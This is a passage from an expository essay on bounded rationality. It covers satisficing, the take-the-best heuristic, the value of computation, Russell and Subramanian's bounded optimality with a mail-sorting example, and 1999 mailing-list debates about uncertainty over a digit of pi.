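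t + (1 − t)²/2 − c.

This equals t only if (1 − t)²/2 = c, so the best threshold is t = 1 − √(2c).

If c is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One offer in five is acceptable, so the seller sees five offers on average and pays 0.10 for them. Her average selling price is 0.90, which leaves 0.80 after that cost. She acts exactly like a satisficer whose aspiration level is 0.8.

Simon answered that a searcher seldom has the information this calculation needs. To find the best price, the seller must know the distribution of offers for all later periods. If offers never exceed 0.75, a seller who holds out for 0.8 will keep paying for offers and never sell. Simon's more "bumbling" seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer and gradually adjusts, so she can sell the house without calculating a probability.

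The calculation also takes time. It is short here because the offers follow a simple pattern, but in most real searches it would be longer, and the seller would have to decide how much time to spend on it. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, argue that optimising under constraints can require even more knowledge and computation than optimising without them. Simon granted that one can describe satisficing as optimisation by adding a cost of computation. But the real problem is then to devise a workable procedure, which later work on the value of computation and resource-rational analysis took up.

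The economists' description also fits any threshold between 0 and 1, because each is the best one for some search cost. A seller who accepts anything above 0.5 is optimising if each offer costs her 0.125. If each offer actually costs 0.02, she nets 0.71 on average, compared with 0.80 for the best threshold. Calling her an optimiser therefore says little about how well she chose, unless one knows the search cost independently. The figures also show that a rough aspiration level can do fairly well.

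### Take-the-best

How well a seller's rule works depends on the offers she gets. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues based a standard of rationality on this dependence. They call a heuristic, or rule of thumb, ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment in which someone uses it. For example, people hear about large cities more often than small ones, so someone who has heard of only one of two cities will do well to guess that it is the larger. The same rule would not help them guess which city has the longer name.

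Their best-known heuristic, take-the-best, is a way to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure. It uses cues, which are facts that tend to go with a higher score. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, give these steps:

1. If you recognise only one of the two things, and recognition tends to go with a higher score, choose that one. If you recognise neither, guess.
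2. If you recognise both, check the most valid cue for each of them.
3. If the cue favours one of them, choose that one and ignore all the other cues.
4. If it does not, go on to the next most valid cue. If no cues are left, guess.

A cue's validity is R/(R + W), where R is the number of right answers it gives in past comparisons and W the number of wrong ones. Comparisons in which the cue favours neither side do not count.

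Gigerenzer and his colleagues illustrate the method with homelessness in American cities, using data published in 1987. Rent control was the most valid of their six cues, with a validity of 0.90, followed by a low vacancy rate.

| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | yes | no | yes | no |
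| Low vacancy rate | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first cue, rent control, is enough to compare Los Angeles with Chicago, and it correctly favours Los Angeles. Chicago and New Orleans both lack rent control, so the vacancy rate decides between them, and it correctly favours Chicago. Rent control wrongly favours New York over Chicago, and no later cue can correct the mistake.

### Twenty data sets

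Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared take-the-best with three other methods on 20 sets of real data, on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. Minimalist works like take-the-best but takes the cues in random order. Dawes's rule counts the cues for and against each option. Multiple regression weights the cues to minimise the squared errors on the known data. They measured how well each method fitted the data used to set it up, and then how well it predicted new cases. Todd and Gigerenzer report the averages.

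| Method | Cues used | Correct in fitting | Correct in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Dawes's rule | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Multiple regression fitted the data most accurately, but take-the-best was three percentage points more accurate at predicting new data and used less than a third as many cues.

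Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's error into parts. Imagine setting up the same method many times, each time with a different sample of data. Its bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth. Its variance is how much its predictions differ from sample to sample. If one measures error by its square, then

expected error = bias² + variance + noise,

where the noise is variation that no method could predict. Someone who always predicts 7, whatever the data, has no variance but probably a large bias. Multiple regression has to estimate a weight for every cue, and in a small sample the weights partly reflect accidents of that sample. Take-the-best ignores relevant information, which adds bias, but its predictions depend on only a few strong cues, which tend to stay strong in new data.

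A separate test with 83 German cities and nine cues supports this explanation. Researchers found the order of cues that gave the most correct answers in one half of the cities, but in the other half this order did worse than simply ordering the cues by validity. However, the formula above holds for squared error, and these tests counted right and wrong answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that bias and variance do not simply add up under that kind of scoring, so the formula explains the results only in outline.

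The results don't show that take-the-best is the best available method. On the same 20 problems, a Bayesian network that took days of computing was up to three percentage points more accurate. Other researchers found that standard machine learning methods, which the original contest left out, did as well as take-the-best.

The success of take-the-best also depends on the environment. It does as well as any weighted sum of the cues if each cue matters more than all the later ones together, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Four of the 20 data sets had this structure. It does worse when good qualities conflict. In a commentary on Todd and Gigerenzer's article, Shanteau and Thomas simulated choices among three options with two cues, and one-reason rules became less accurate when a high score on one cue tended to go with a low score on the other. A shopper who looks only at price, for example,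 will tend to buy poor products.

This raises a problem like the one Simon posed for the optimising seller. Before using take-the-best, a person has to learn how valid the cues are, rank them, and know when the rule is appropriate. Shanks and Lagnado, in another commentary, argued that this extra work could cancel much of its advantage. Todd and Gigerenzer admitted that they had not yet explained how people select a heuristic. In a later experiment, Rieskamp and Otto asked people to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. People's choices came to match take-the-best more often when feedback favoured it, and less often when feedback favoured weighing all the cues. People can therefore learn partly from experience which rule to use, without calculating which is best.

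### Choosing a standard of success

Critics object that judging a heuristic successful requires a standard of success, which ecological rationality does not supply. The percentage of correct answers is not an adequate standard. Fewer than 3% of credit card transactions are fraudulent, so a program that labels every transaction legitimate is right more than 97% of the time but catches no fraud. Judging the program requires deciding how bad it is to miss a fraud and how bad it is to block an honest customer, and expected utility theory offers a way to weigh the two.

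Todd and Gigerenzer reply that they do have standards of accuracy, speed and using little information, and that the importance of each depends on the situation. They reject consistency as the test of rationality. A person using Minimalist can violate transitivity and still make fairly accurate judgments. They add that simple rules sometimes beat complex ones on all three measures at once. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, report a lack of evidence that people's actual inconsistencies harm them.

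This reply is a reason to judge rules by their results, but it doesn't settle what to do when the measures conflict. A slower rule may save more patients, and someone then has to decide how much delay each life is worth. A designer could make that decision by expected utility, averaging over the cases in which the rule will be used, even if the people who use it never calculate anything. Simon had accepted something like this in 1955, when he wrote that we usually need a broader criterion that covers both procedures to decide whether one is more rational than the other. Computer scientists later proposed one such criterion, bounded optimality, which a machine meets if it has the program that performs best, on average, among those it can run.

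## Counting the cost of thinking and judging whole programs, 1952 to 1997

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should include the cost of thinking when evaluating a choice. His *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. By 1971 he was distinguishing two types of rationality. Type I is ordinary expected utility maximisation, and Type II he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Simon had doubted that limited creatures should try to maximise at all, whereas Good kept maximisation and added a cost that the theory had left out.

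In 1967, Savage himself asked whether his theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" His example was a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi. Taken strictly, the theory requires the bettor to compute the digit, even if the work would cost more than the prize. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) opens with Savage's question.

### Free information

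Good proved a theorem, in a short note also from 1967, about learning that costs nothing. Suppose an agent must choose an act a and can first look at the result e of some test. If it chooses without looking, the best it can expect is

max over a of [ Σ P(e) × EU(a given e) ],

where the sum runs over the possible results. If it looks first and then takes the best act for whatever it has seen, it can expect

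Σ P(e) × [ max over a of EU(a given e) ].

Looking at the evidence before acting can't lower expected utility, because for each possible result the best act does at least as well as the act the agent would have chosen without looking. It raises expected utility if some result with a positive probability would make a different act better.

The umbrella example can be used to calculate the value of a forecast. Without one, the walker takes the umbrella and has an expected utility of 5. With a perfect forecast, the walker takes it when rain is coming, for a utility of 5, and otherwise leaves it at home, for a utility of 10. The expected utility becomes 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, so the forecast is worth 2. A forecast is worth nothing if the chance of rain stays above one half whatever it predicts, since the walker would take the umbrella anyway.

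The theorem is about averages, so an imperfect forecast can still get the walker wet. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule. The maxmin agent who would pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow isn't a counterexample, because she doesn't maximise expected utility. According to Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Bayesians usually reply that other apparent exceptions hide a cost of learning. Once that cost is explicit, the agent can weigh it against the benefit of a better choice.

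### The value of a computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to thought in a 1991 book. As Furcy (1999), in a summary of *Do the right thing*, explains, they treated computations as actions with utilities of their own. A computation uses up time, and it may lead the agent to act differently. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, gives the book's formula for the value of a computation S:

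V(S) = [U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|).

Here α is the action that looks best before the computation S, α_S is the action that looks best after it, |S| is the time S takes and TC is the cost of that time. The agent doesn't yet know the result of S, so it takes the expected value of the difference in brackets. It carries out the computation with the highest value, repeats this until no computation has a positive value, and then acts.

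Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth either 0 or 18, with equal chance. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that doesn't think takes A. If thinking reveals B's value, half the time the agent finds that B is worthless, takes A anyway and gains nothing. The other half of the time, it finds that B is worth 18 and gains 8 by switching. The expected gain from thinking is 4, so the agent should think only if thinking costs less than 4.

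The formula treats a given delay as equally harmful whichever action the agent ends up choosing. That is reasonable for someone who keeps a taxi waiting while deciding where to go. It works less well when delay spoils only one of the options, as when a buyer is choosing between a house with a rival bidder and one that nobody else wants.

A harder problem arises when the value of one computation depends on the next. Suppose finding out about B takes two steps, each of which takes 1 off the agent's payoff. Each step gives a yes or a no with equal chance, and B is worth 18 if the answers match and 0 if they differ. After one answer, the chance of a match is still one half, so B still looks worth 9 and the agent still prefers A. The first step alone is therefore worth −1. An agent that looks only one step ahead will choose A immediately, although the two steps together are worth 4 − 2 = 2.

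Russell and Wefald nevertheless looked only one step ahead, because considering every possible sequence of computations would take far too long. They valued each computation as if the agent would act immediately after it. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) called this assumption "untenable in general", but they used it in an Othello program that chose which positions to examine by the estimated value of examining them. The program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs judged positions in the same way, and the winner examined significantly fewer of them. At least in Othello, then, using a poor approximation to the value of computation can be better than ignoring that value.

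The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz described a puzzle for this approach in 2017. An agent can go left, go right, or calculate which of the two has the higher expected utility and then do that. The agent could skip the effort of calculating and directly take whichever direction the calculation would favour, so calculating never seems to have the highest expected utility.

The puzzle assumes that the agent knows expected utilities it hasn't worked out. Someone who doesn't know which direction has the highest expected utility can't simply take it. An agent can find thinking worthwhile only if it is uncertain about what its own information implies, and Savage's agent never has this uncertainty because it is logically omniscient.

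### Deciding how long to think

Type II rationality requires an agent to choose its thinking well, and that choice takes thought too. Suppose finding out what B is worth reduces the agent's gain by 3. Finding out then yields 14 − 3 = 11 on average, which is better than taking A for 10. But the agent has to work this out, and if doing so reduces its gain by another 2, it ends up with 9 on average and would have done better to take A at once. It could first consider whether the comparison is worth working out, but that would reduce its gain further.

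The economist John Conlisk wrote P for the original problem and F(P) for that problem with the cost of deliberation included. Solving F(P) also takes deliberation, so the agent ought to solve F(F(P)), then F(F(F(P))), and so on. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, reports that researchers who count deliberation costs almost always ignore this regress and assume that F(P) is good enough. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) describes deciding what to think about as harder than the agent's original problem, and finds that most recent studies use greedy or approximate solutions.

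People do stop deliberating about how to decide. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin takes the philosophical problem to be explaining what would make it rational to stop at one point instead of another.

The economist Lipman asked whether the regress makes it inconsistent to describe a limited agent as choosing the best way to decide. If people choose actions imperfectly because choosing well takes effort, why would they choose decision procedures perfectly?

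In Lipman's example, someone can have either $100 or f(1) dollars, where f(1) is 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it isn't. The person has the rule and in that sense knows f, but he doesn't know which prize is larger. Lipman borrows an idea from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and describes the person as treating both answers as possible, even though one is logically impossible. He models thinking as the process of ruling out impossible states.

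Once the person is uncertain about f(1), he has more options than the two prizes. He can try to compute f(1) or look for an approximation. But he may not know how hard the computation is, or whether his calculator can handle it, so he might buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language first. New options bring new uncertainty, and new uncertainty brings new options for resolving it. Lipman wrote U for the step from a set of options to the agent's uncertainty about them, and D for the step from that uncertainty to the enlarged set of options. The regress ends if there is a set of options O such that

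O = D(U(O)).

Mathematicians call this a fixed point. Such a set already includes every way the agent has of learning more about the options in it.

Lipman looked for a fixed point by starting with the original actions and applying the two steps repeatedly. In general, even infinitely many rounds, one for each whole number, are not enough to reach it. After all those rounds, a new procedure becomes available that first computes something about the uncertainty from round one, then something about the uncertainty from round two, and so on without end. No single round includes this procedure, because it draws on all of them.

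Lipman therefore continued the rounds using transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. He proved that the process eventually reaches a fixed point, where a further round adds nothing, provided there is a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can draw on. Without this limit, the possible computations would always outnumber the states meant to describe the agent's uncertainty about them, so there would be no fixed point.

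Only the economist modelling the agent has to go through these rounds, in order to describe the agent's situation completely. At the fixed point, the description covers every option the agent can think of, including every way to think further, and how good each one seems to him. Lipman argues that the agent will then choose the option that seems best, because nothing is left that could explain a different choice. We can therefore say consistently that a limited agent chooses his best decision procedure.

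This answers Savage's worry about paradox, but it is weak as a standard of rational choice. "Best" means best by the agent's own judgement, which may be badly mistaken. Someone who feels sure for no good reason that the 500-digit number is prime will take the $100 and still satisfy Lipman's description. The proof shows that a fixed point exists but not how to construct one, and it takes the agent's first impressions as given. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure.

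First impressions can depend on logically irrelevant details. Lipman imagines a game with 45,000 strategies in which the second on the list is always better than the first. A player will probably notice this and avoid the first strategy. If the better strategy were in row 20,000 instead, the player might well miss it, although the game would be the same.

### Four standards of rationality

Russell proposed leaving decisions about how an agent should think to its designer. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian compared four standards that artificial intelligence might aim for, and Russell returned to them in 1997.

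- Perfect rationality: at every instant the agent takes the action that maximises expected utility, given what it has observed. Choosing an action takes computing and computing takes time, so no such agent exists except in trivial environments.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually returns the choice that was right when it began to deliberate. A chess program can meet this standard and take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.
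- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent finds the best combination of computations and action. Finding it takes time as well, and is often harder than the decision itself.
- Bounded optimality: the agent runs the program that performs best, on average, among those its machine can run. Somebody still has to find that program, and a different machine or a different set of problems may call for another one.

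Russell and Subramanian read Good's Type II rationality as the metalevel standard, though they allow that he may have meant something broader. Good suggested a simple, nearly practical way for a chess program to choose which positions to examine, but it was far from optimal. For a single move, it is hard to see how a Type II agent could justify examining anything less than the best set of positions. A designer choosing one program for thousands of games can justify a rough rule, because it saves time in every game. If a designer is preparing an agent for only one decision in one situation, the metalevel standard and bounded optimality coincide.

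Bounded optimality stops the regress because the designer's time doesn't count against the agent's. An engineer can spend a year on a program that must answer within a second. The program doesn't have to use any of that second to calculate how long to deliberate, unless the engineer found that doing so improves the results.

Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) describes two ways philosophers have responded to the regress. Some weaken the norms a rational agent must meet, while others let the rationality of behaviour depend on that of the deliberation that produced it. Bounded optimality resembles the second response, but Russell and Subramanian judge a program by its results and don't require it to deliberate at all. Like Good, they don't weaken the norm of maximising, but they apply it to programs.

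### The best program for a machine

In Russell and Subramanian's definition, a program l runs on a machine M, taking in observations and producing an action, or no action, at each moment. They write Agent(l, M) for the resulting rule, which specifies what the agent does after any history of observations. The rule includes delays, since the agent does nothing while the program is still computing.

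The designer also needs a set of environments E, with a probability p(e) for each environment e, and a utility function U over everything that happens in an environment. The value of a program is then its expected utility,

V(Agent(l, M), E, U) = Σ p(e) × U(what happens when Agent(l, M) acts in e).

A program is bounded optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value:

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(Agent(l, M), E, U).

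Here L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and argmax means the program with the highest value. If V were maximised over all rules that map observations to actions, even those a machine could not follow in time, the definition would describe perfect rationality.

One example is a personal computer that plays chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. A program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move in principle but run out of time, which the definition counts as a loss. With 8 megabytes of memory, the machine can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small share of them play legal chess, but because the number of programs is finite, at least one must have the best expected score. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explained that he wanted a definition that was certain to have a solution.

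The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain or calculate with it. A satisficing program, for example, is bounded optimal if no other program the machine can run does better. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* makes the related argument that rationality, for agents with limited computing power, is best seen as a property of the relationship between agent and designer.

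A limit on the machine can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds and have unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium is to defect every time. Abraham Neyman proved that if the players are simple machines with a limited number of internal states, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate, as long as the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian cite this theorem and call it essentially a bounded optimality result, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

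### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian admitted that they couldn't yet identify the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer, but they solved the design problem for a much simpler task. A machine scans the postal code on a letter and must send the letter to the right bin, or reject it, before the next one arrives. When a signal indicates that the next letter is coming, the machine acts on the best answer it has.

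The machine has a set of procedures for reading the code. Each has a running time t and a quality q, here the chance that it reads the code correctly. A program is a sequence of procedures, and the machine keeps the answer from the best one it has completed.

If the designer knows exactly when the next letter will come, the best program is a single procedure, the most accurate one that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second costs c, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest q − ct. A sequence can do better when the arrival time is uncertain, because a quick procedure provides an answer in case the next letter comes early. If the procedures run in order of increasing quality, the value of the sequence is

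q₁ × P(deadline after procedure 1 ends) + (q₂ − q₁) × P(deadline after procedure 2 ends) + …

Each procedure adds its improvement over the previous one, multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time.

Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures, in which the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first ten seconds.

| Procedure | Running time | Quality |
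|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| r₂ | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| r₃ | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

Running r₁ and then r₂ gives a first answer after 2 seconds and a better one after 7. This sequence is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25. Adding r₃ would not change its value, because r₃ would finish after 14 seconds. Running r₃ alone is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and running r₂ alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the sequence is no better than r₂ alone. If r₁ took one second instead of two, the sequence would be worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.30, more than any procedure run alone.

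With many procedures there are too many sequences to check one by one. Russell and Subramanian gave an algorithm that builds the best sequence step by step, using a table. For each procedure and finishing time, the table records the best value obtainable from a sequence that ends with that procedure at that time. For n procedures with a total running time of L, the amount of computation grows in proportion to n²L.

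They then simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks whose running times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), about 59% after one second and 99% after five. They compared the best sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule chose the network whose running time equalled the average gap between letters, and the other chose a network that would finish in 90% of cases.

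The best sequence and the best single network both achieved the most per second when letters arrived at about six a minute. At that rate the sequence did about 7% better, without extra computing power. When letters arrived more slowly, it did better because it rejected fewer of them. In another test, the gaps between letters became more variable but still averaged 20 seconds. The sequence's performance hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew.

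The simulation depends on an assumed accuracy curve, so the 7% figure is weak evidence about real mail. The proof of optimality covers only sequences of the given networks, and a better program might share work between networks or examine the handwriting before choosing one. The results also do not cover deadlines that come without warning, such as when a researcher keeps improving a paper and a rival may publish first.

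### Programs for an unknown deadline

The best program for one machine may not be the best for a slightly faster one. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, modelled on how computer scientists compare algorithms. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors, such as whether one algorithm takes twice as many steps as another, and ask how running time grows as problems get larger.

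Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine made k times faster. A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

In other words, on a machine k times faster, the program does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on all sufficiently complex problems. This guarantee is informative only if k is fairly small. Russell and Subramanian proved that algorithms that are optimal in the usual computer science sense are a special case of such programs.

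The looser standard lets one program handle many kinds of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian find a good program for a short deadline ε, another for 2ε, another for 4ε, and so on, doubling the deadline each time. The universal program runs these one after another. In the example with three procedures and ε equal to one second, nothing finishes within one second, r₁ is best for deadlines of two and four seconds, and r₃ is best for eight. The universal program therefore begins with r₁, r₁, r₃.

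The universal program wastes time by running r₁ twice, but a machine four times faster makes up for this. On that machine, its answer has quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the sequence designed for a deadline within ten seconds, r₁ and then r₂, reaches 0.2 after two seconds and 0.5 after seven. The universal program's answer on the faster machine is at least as good at every moment.

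The same factor of four is enough in general. Suppose a program designed for a specific deadline gives its answer at time t. One of the doubling deadlines falls between t and 2t, and the program for that deadline gives an answer at least as good. Running that program and all those for shorter deadlines takes less than twice its deadline, and therefore less than 4t, so a machine four times faster finishes within t. If the component programs themselves need a faster machine to match the programs they are compared with, the total speedup required is four times that factor.

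If a signal announces the deadline, the universal program stops when the signal comes. If an answer instead loses value at a steady rate as time passes, the program needs another stopping rule. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, a term they had used for Simon's satisficing. This level is the quality of the answer that a program designed for that rate of loss would give, and the universal program stops as soon as it has an answer that good.

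With this construction, the designer doesn't need to know the deadline, but the agent needs a faster machine. The designer must still know what the agent should achieve, because the construction allows only the effect of time to vary, not how the actions themselves are ranked.

### Who chooses the problems and who solves them

Das calls bounded optimality the right goal for designing agents but raises two objections to it. One concerns the environments over which the designer averages a program's performance. Suppose one sorting program reads 99% of printed codes and 60% of handwritten ones, while another reads 90% and 80%. The first program is better if more than about 69% of the letters are printed, and the second is better if fewer are. A designer whose estimate falls on the wrong side of that threshold will choose the wrong program, and the definition includes no method for estimating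 the proportions.

The problem is worse for an agent that has to learn. Das imagines Mary, who sees 100 cases one at a time, predicts a yes or a no for each, and earns a point for each correct answer. In theory she should start with a prior and update it by Bayes's rule after every case, but the calculation is usually too long. She could instead use one of several standard learning algorithms, but none is clearly better than the others across all the subjects she might have to predict.

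An agent with many tasks may have to divide its memory and time among them, so the best program overall may not be the best for any single task. Das suggests that this could explain some human departures from expected utility, and that heuristics like those Gigerenzer studies may be bounded optimal for a brain with many other tasks. Testing this would require a list of the brain's tasks and some measure of success at them, which Das does not supply.

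His other objection is that the design problem is usually intractable. Even with the right set of problems, nobody may be able to find the best program or prove that it is the best. The designer has taken over the burden of rationality from the agent, "but the burden still exists". Das thinks it makes more sense to ask a designer for one great effort than to ask an agent for a perfect choice of computations every time it acts. But a designer also has limited time, and must eventually stop looking for a better program.

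Russell and Subramanian's results on learning weaken both objections in simple cases. If each procedure the sorter has learned is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most ε + 2ε_q. With ε = 0.01 and ε_q = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.05. But the result assumes that the training letters resemble those the machine will later sort. Russell and Subramanian also point out that an agent that learns on the job may have to rewrite its own program as circumstances change. Such an agent does part of the designer's work while it runs, so it must again spend time deciding how to think.

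Das proposes a practical test in place of a proof. Designers should try agents on the most realistic problems they can and use the best program known, the one they would choose if they had to hand over their own decisions in that area to a machine. By this test, take-the-best is a good choice in any area for as long as nobody knows of a better rule that runs on the same resources.

Expected utility remains the designer's measure of success. A designer who maximises V follows the rule that von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage defended, but applies it to programs instead of acts. The program itself need not satisfy their axioms. A designer who rejects the independence axiom could rank programs another way, such as by the maxmin rule, and Russell and Subramanian's V* already uses the worst case instead of an average. Judging programs instead of acts therefore does not settle the dispute over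 the axioms, because the designer still needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

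## Uncertainty about mathematics on three mailing lists, 1999 to 2005

Savage's problem of how to bet on a remote digit of pi came up again in March 1999 on an internet mailing list. Over the next six years, members of three such lists debated how an agent should treat mathematical statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Researchers now use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about statements that logic or mathematics already settles. The debate also covered an economist's axioms for people who don't see all the consequences of what they know, and two designs for ideal artificial agents.

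### The lists

Extropians was a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. In April 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced his own list for people interested in superhuman intelligence. In the announcement, he described the favourite topics on Extropians as spectacular technology, futuristic science and psychology, anarcho-capitalist ethics and policy in the remote future. Some members complained that Extropians paid too little attention to what to do now.

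Wei Dai, a cryptographer, raised the problem of mathematical uncertainty on three mailing lists: Extropians, everything-list and SL4. He announced everything-list on 15 January 1998. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, it was for discussing modal realism, the idea that all possible universes exist. SL4 followed in February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling an idea about the future is. According to a member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, SL4 was an offshoot of Extropians, and its biggest topic was artificial general intelligence. Some discussions ran on both SL4 and a fourth list, AGI, which was devoted to that subject.

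### Twenty people and a digit of pi

On 27 March 1999 Dai sent the Extropians list a puzzle under the title *reasoning under computational limitations*. You wake up in a universe with 20 people. Ten of them have the numbers 0 to 9, one each. The other ten all have the same number, the 100!-th digit of pi. You know your own number but nobody else's, and you have to guess the digit. You have no hope of computing it, because 100!, or 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 100, is 158 digits long.

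Dai's intuition was that you should guess your own number. He asked whether this was correct, and whether some extension of probability theory could justify it. Three people replied within an hour, and all agreed with the guess.

Bayes's rule gives the same answer. Suppose your number is 7. Before you learned it, you gave each digit a probability of 1/10 and thought you were equally likely to be any of the 20 people. If the digit is 7, eleven people have a 7, so your chance of having one is 11/20. If the digit is anything else, only one person has a 7, and your chance is 1/20. The probability that the digit is 7 is therefore

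(1/10 × 11/20) / (1/10 × 11/20 + 9/10 × 1/20) = 11/20.

Every other digit drops from 1/10 to 1/20.

Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion by counting. Eleven people have the correct digit and nine people have nine different wrong ones, so yours is probably correct. He added that you should guess your own number even if there were only four people and just one had the right digit. Your number would then be right with probability 1/4. A different digit chosen at random would be right with probability 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/12, because your number would have to be wrong and you would have to pick the correct digit from the other nine. Ross Finlayson put the answer to the original puzzle at 55%.

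The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, derived the answer from his Self-Sampling Assumption, which tells you to treat yourself as one observer picked at random from all those who exist. Here, that makes you equally likely to be any of the 20 people. Bostrom called reasoning under computational limitations a very underdeveloped field, but he doubted that much of it would apply to the puzzle.

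### Where the one in ten comes from

The next day Dai pointed out that these answers also relied on a probability of 1/10 for each digit. The 100!-th digit of pi has a definite value and isn't random, so he asked what justifies treating all ten digits as equally likely. More generally, he asked whether it always makes sense to reason as if the answer to a computational problem we can't solve had a probability distribution, and how to find that distribution.

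The starting probabilities can change the best guess. Suppose you doubted that the digit was 7, and gave 7 a probability of 1/100 and each other digit 11/100. If you then found that your number was 7, its probability would rise to 1/10 and the other nine digits would fall to 1/10 each. Your own number would be no better a guess than any other. Yudkowsky's count shows that eleven of the 20 people will be right if they all guess their own numbers, but not that someone should guess their own number if they already thought it unlikely.

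Lee Daniel Crocker considered pi irrelevant to the puzzle, since a poker player works out the odds on the next card even though the shuffle has already determined it. Treating the digit of pi like the card seems sensible as practical advice, but the two differ in Savage's theory. The shuffle could have turned out otherwise, so the theory has a state of the world for each order of the cards, and the player doesn't know which state is actual. The digit of pi is the same in every consistent state. A logically omniscient agent therefore knows the digit from the start and can't learn anything about it from its own number.

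By that standard, giving each digit a probability of 1/10 is a mistake. If the digit is 3, someone who buys a $10 ticket that pays $100 for a 7 will lose $10 in every possible state of the world, so a single bet is enough for a Dutch book. But a bookmaker who also can't compute the digit can't tell which tickets to sell.

Bostrom replied that no objective chance was needed. As Dai quoted him, you can use a person's subjective probability, which you find by asking what odds they would accept. This explains what it means for someone to have a probability of 1/10 for a digit of pi, but not whether 1/10 is reasonable.

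Dai went on to treat mathematical uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty. He imagined a machine that computes a digit of pi, then creates one person if the digit is odd and ten people if it is even. The Self-Indication Axiom says that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many people exist. If you find yourself in this universe, and odd and even were equally likely to begin with, the axiom implies that you should assign a probability of 10/11 to the digit being even. Bostrom thought that the axiom had unacceptable consequences elsewhere and that replacing a coin toss with a digit of pi did not settle the matter. Dai found the axiom more obviously true for the digit than for a coin toss.

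In June, on everything-list, Dai applied the same reasoning to a computer's output. He had asked the program Mathematica for pi and seen "3.14159". He took this as evidence about pi, because he would have been very unlikely to see those digits if they were wrong. A logically omniscient agent would not need such evidence.

By April the Extropians thread was also discussing the case of infinitely many observers, where it is unclear how likely you are to be any one of them. Bostrom suggested that the rational probabilities might be indeterminate. Dai asked whether this meant that a rational person could believe anything, or that they should assign the value "indeterminate", and in that case how they should decide whether to take a bet. Bostrom answered, "The former." On this view, one person can accept a bet and another refuse it on the same evidence without either being irrational. On the other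 reading, a person could decide using Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule. If the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, the rule values the bet at its worst case, so a person following it would pay nothing for the bet.

### Impossible possible worlds

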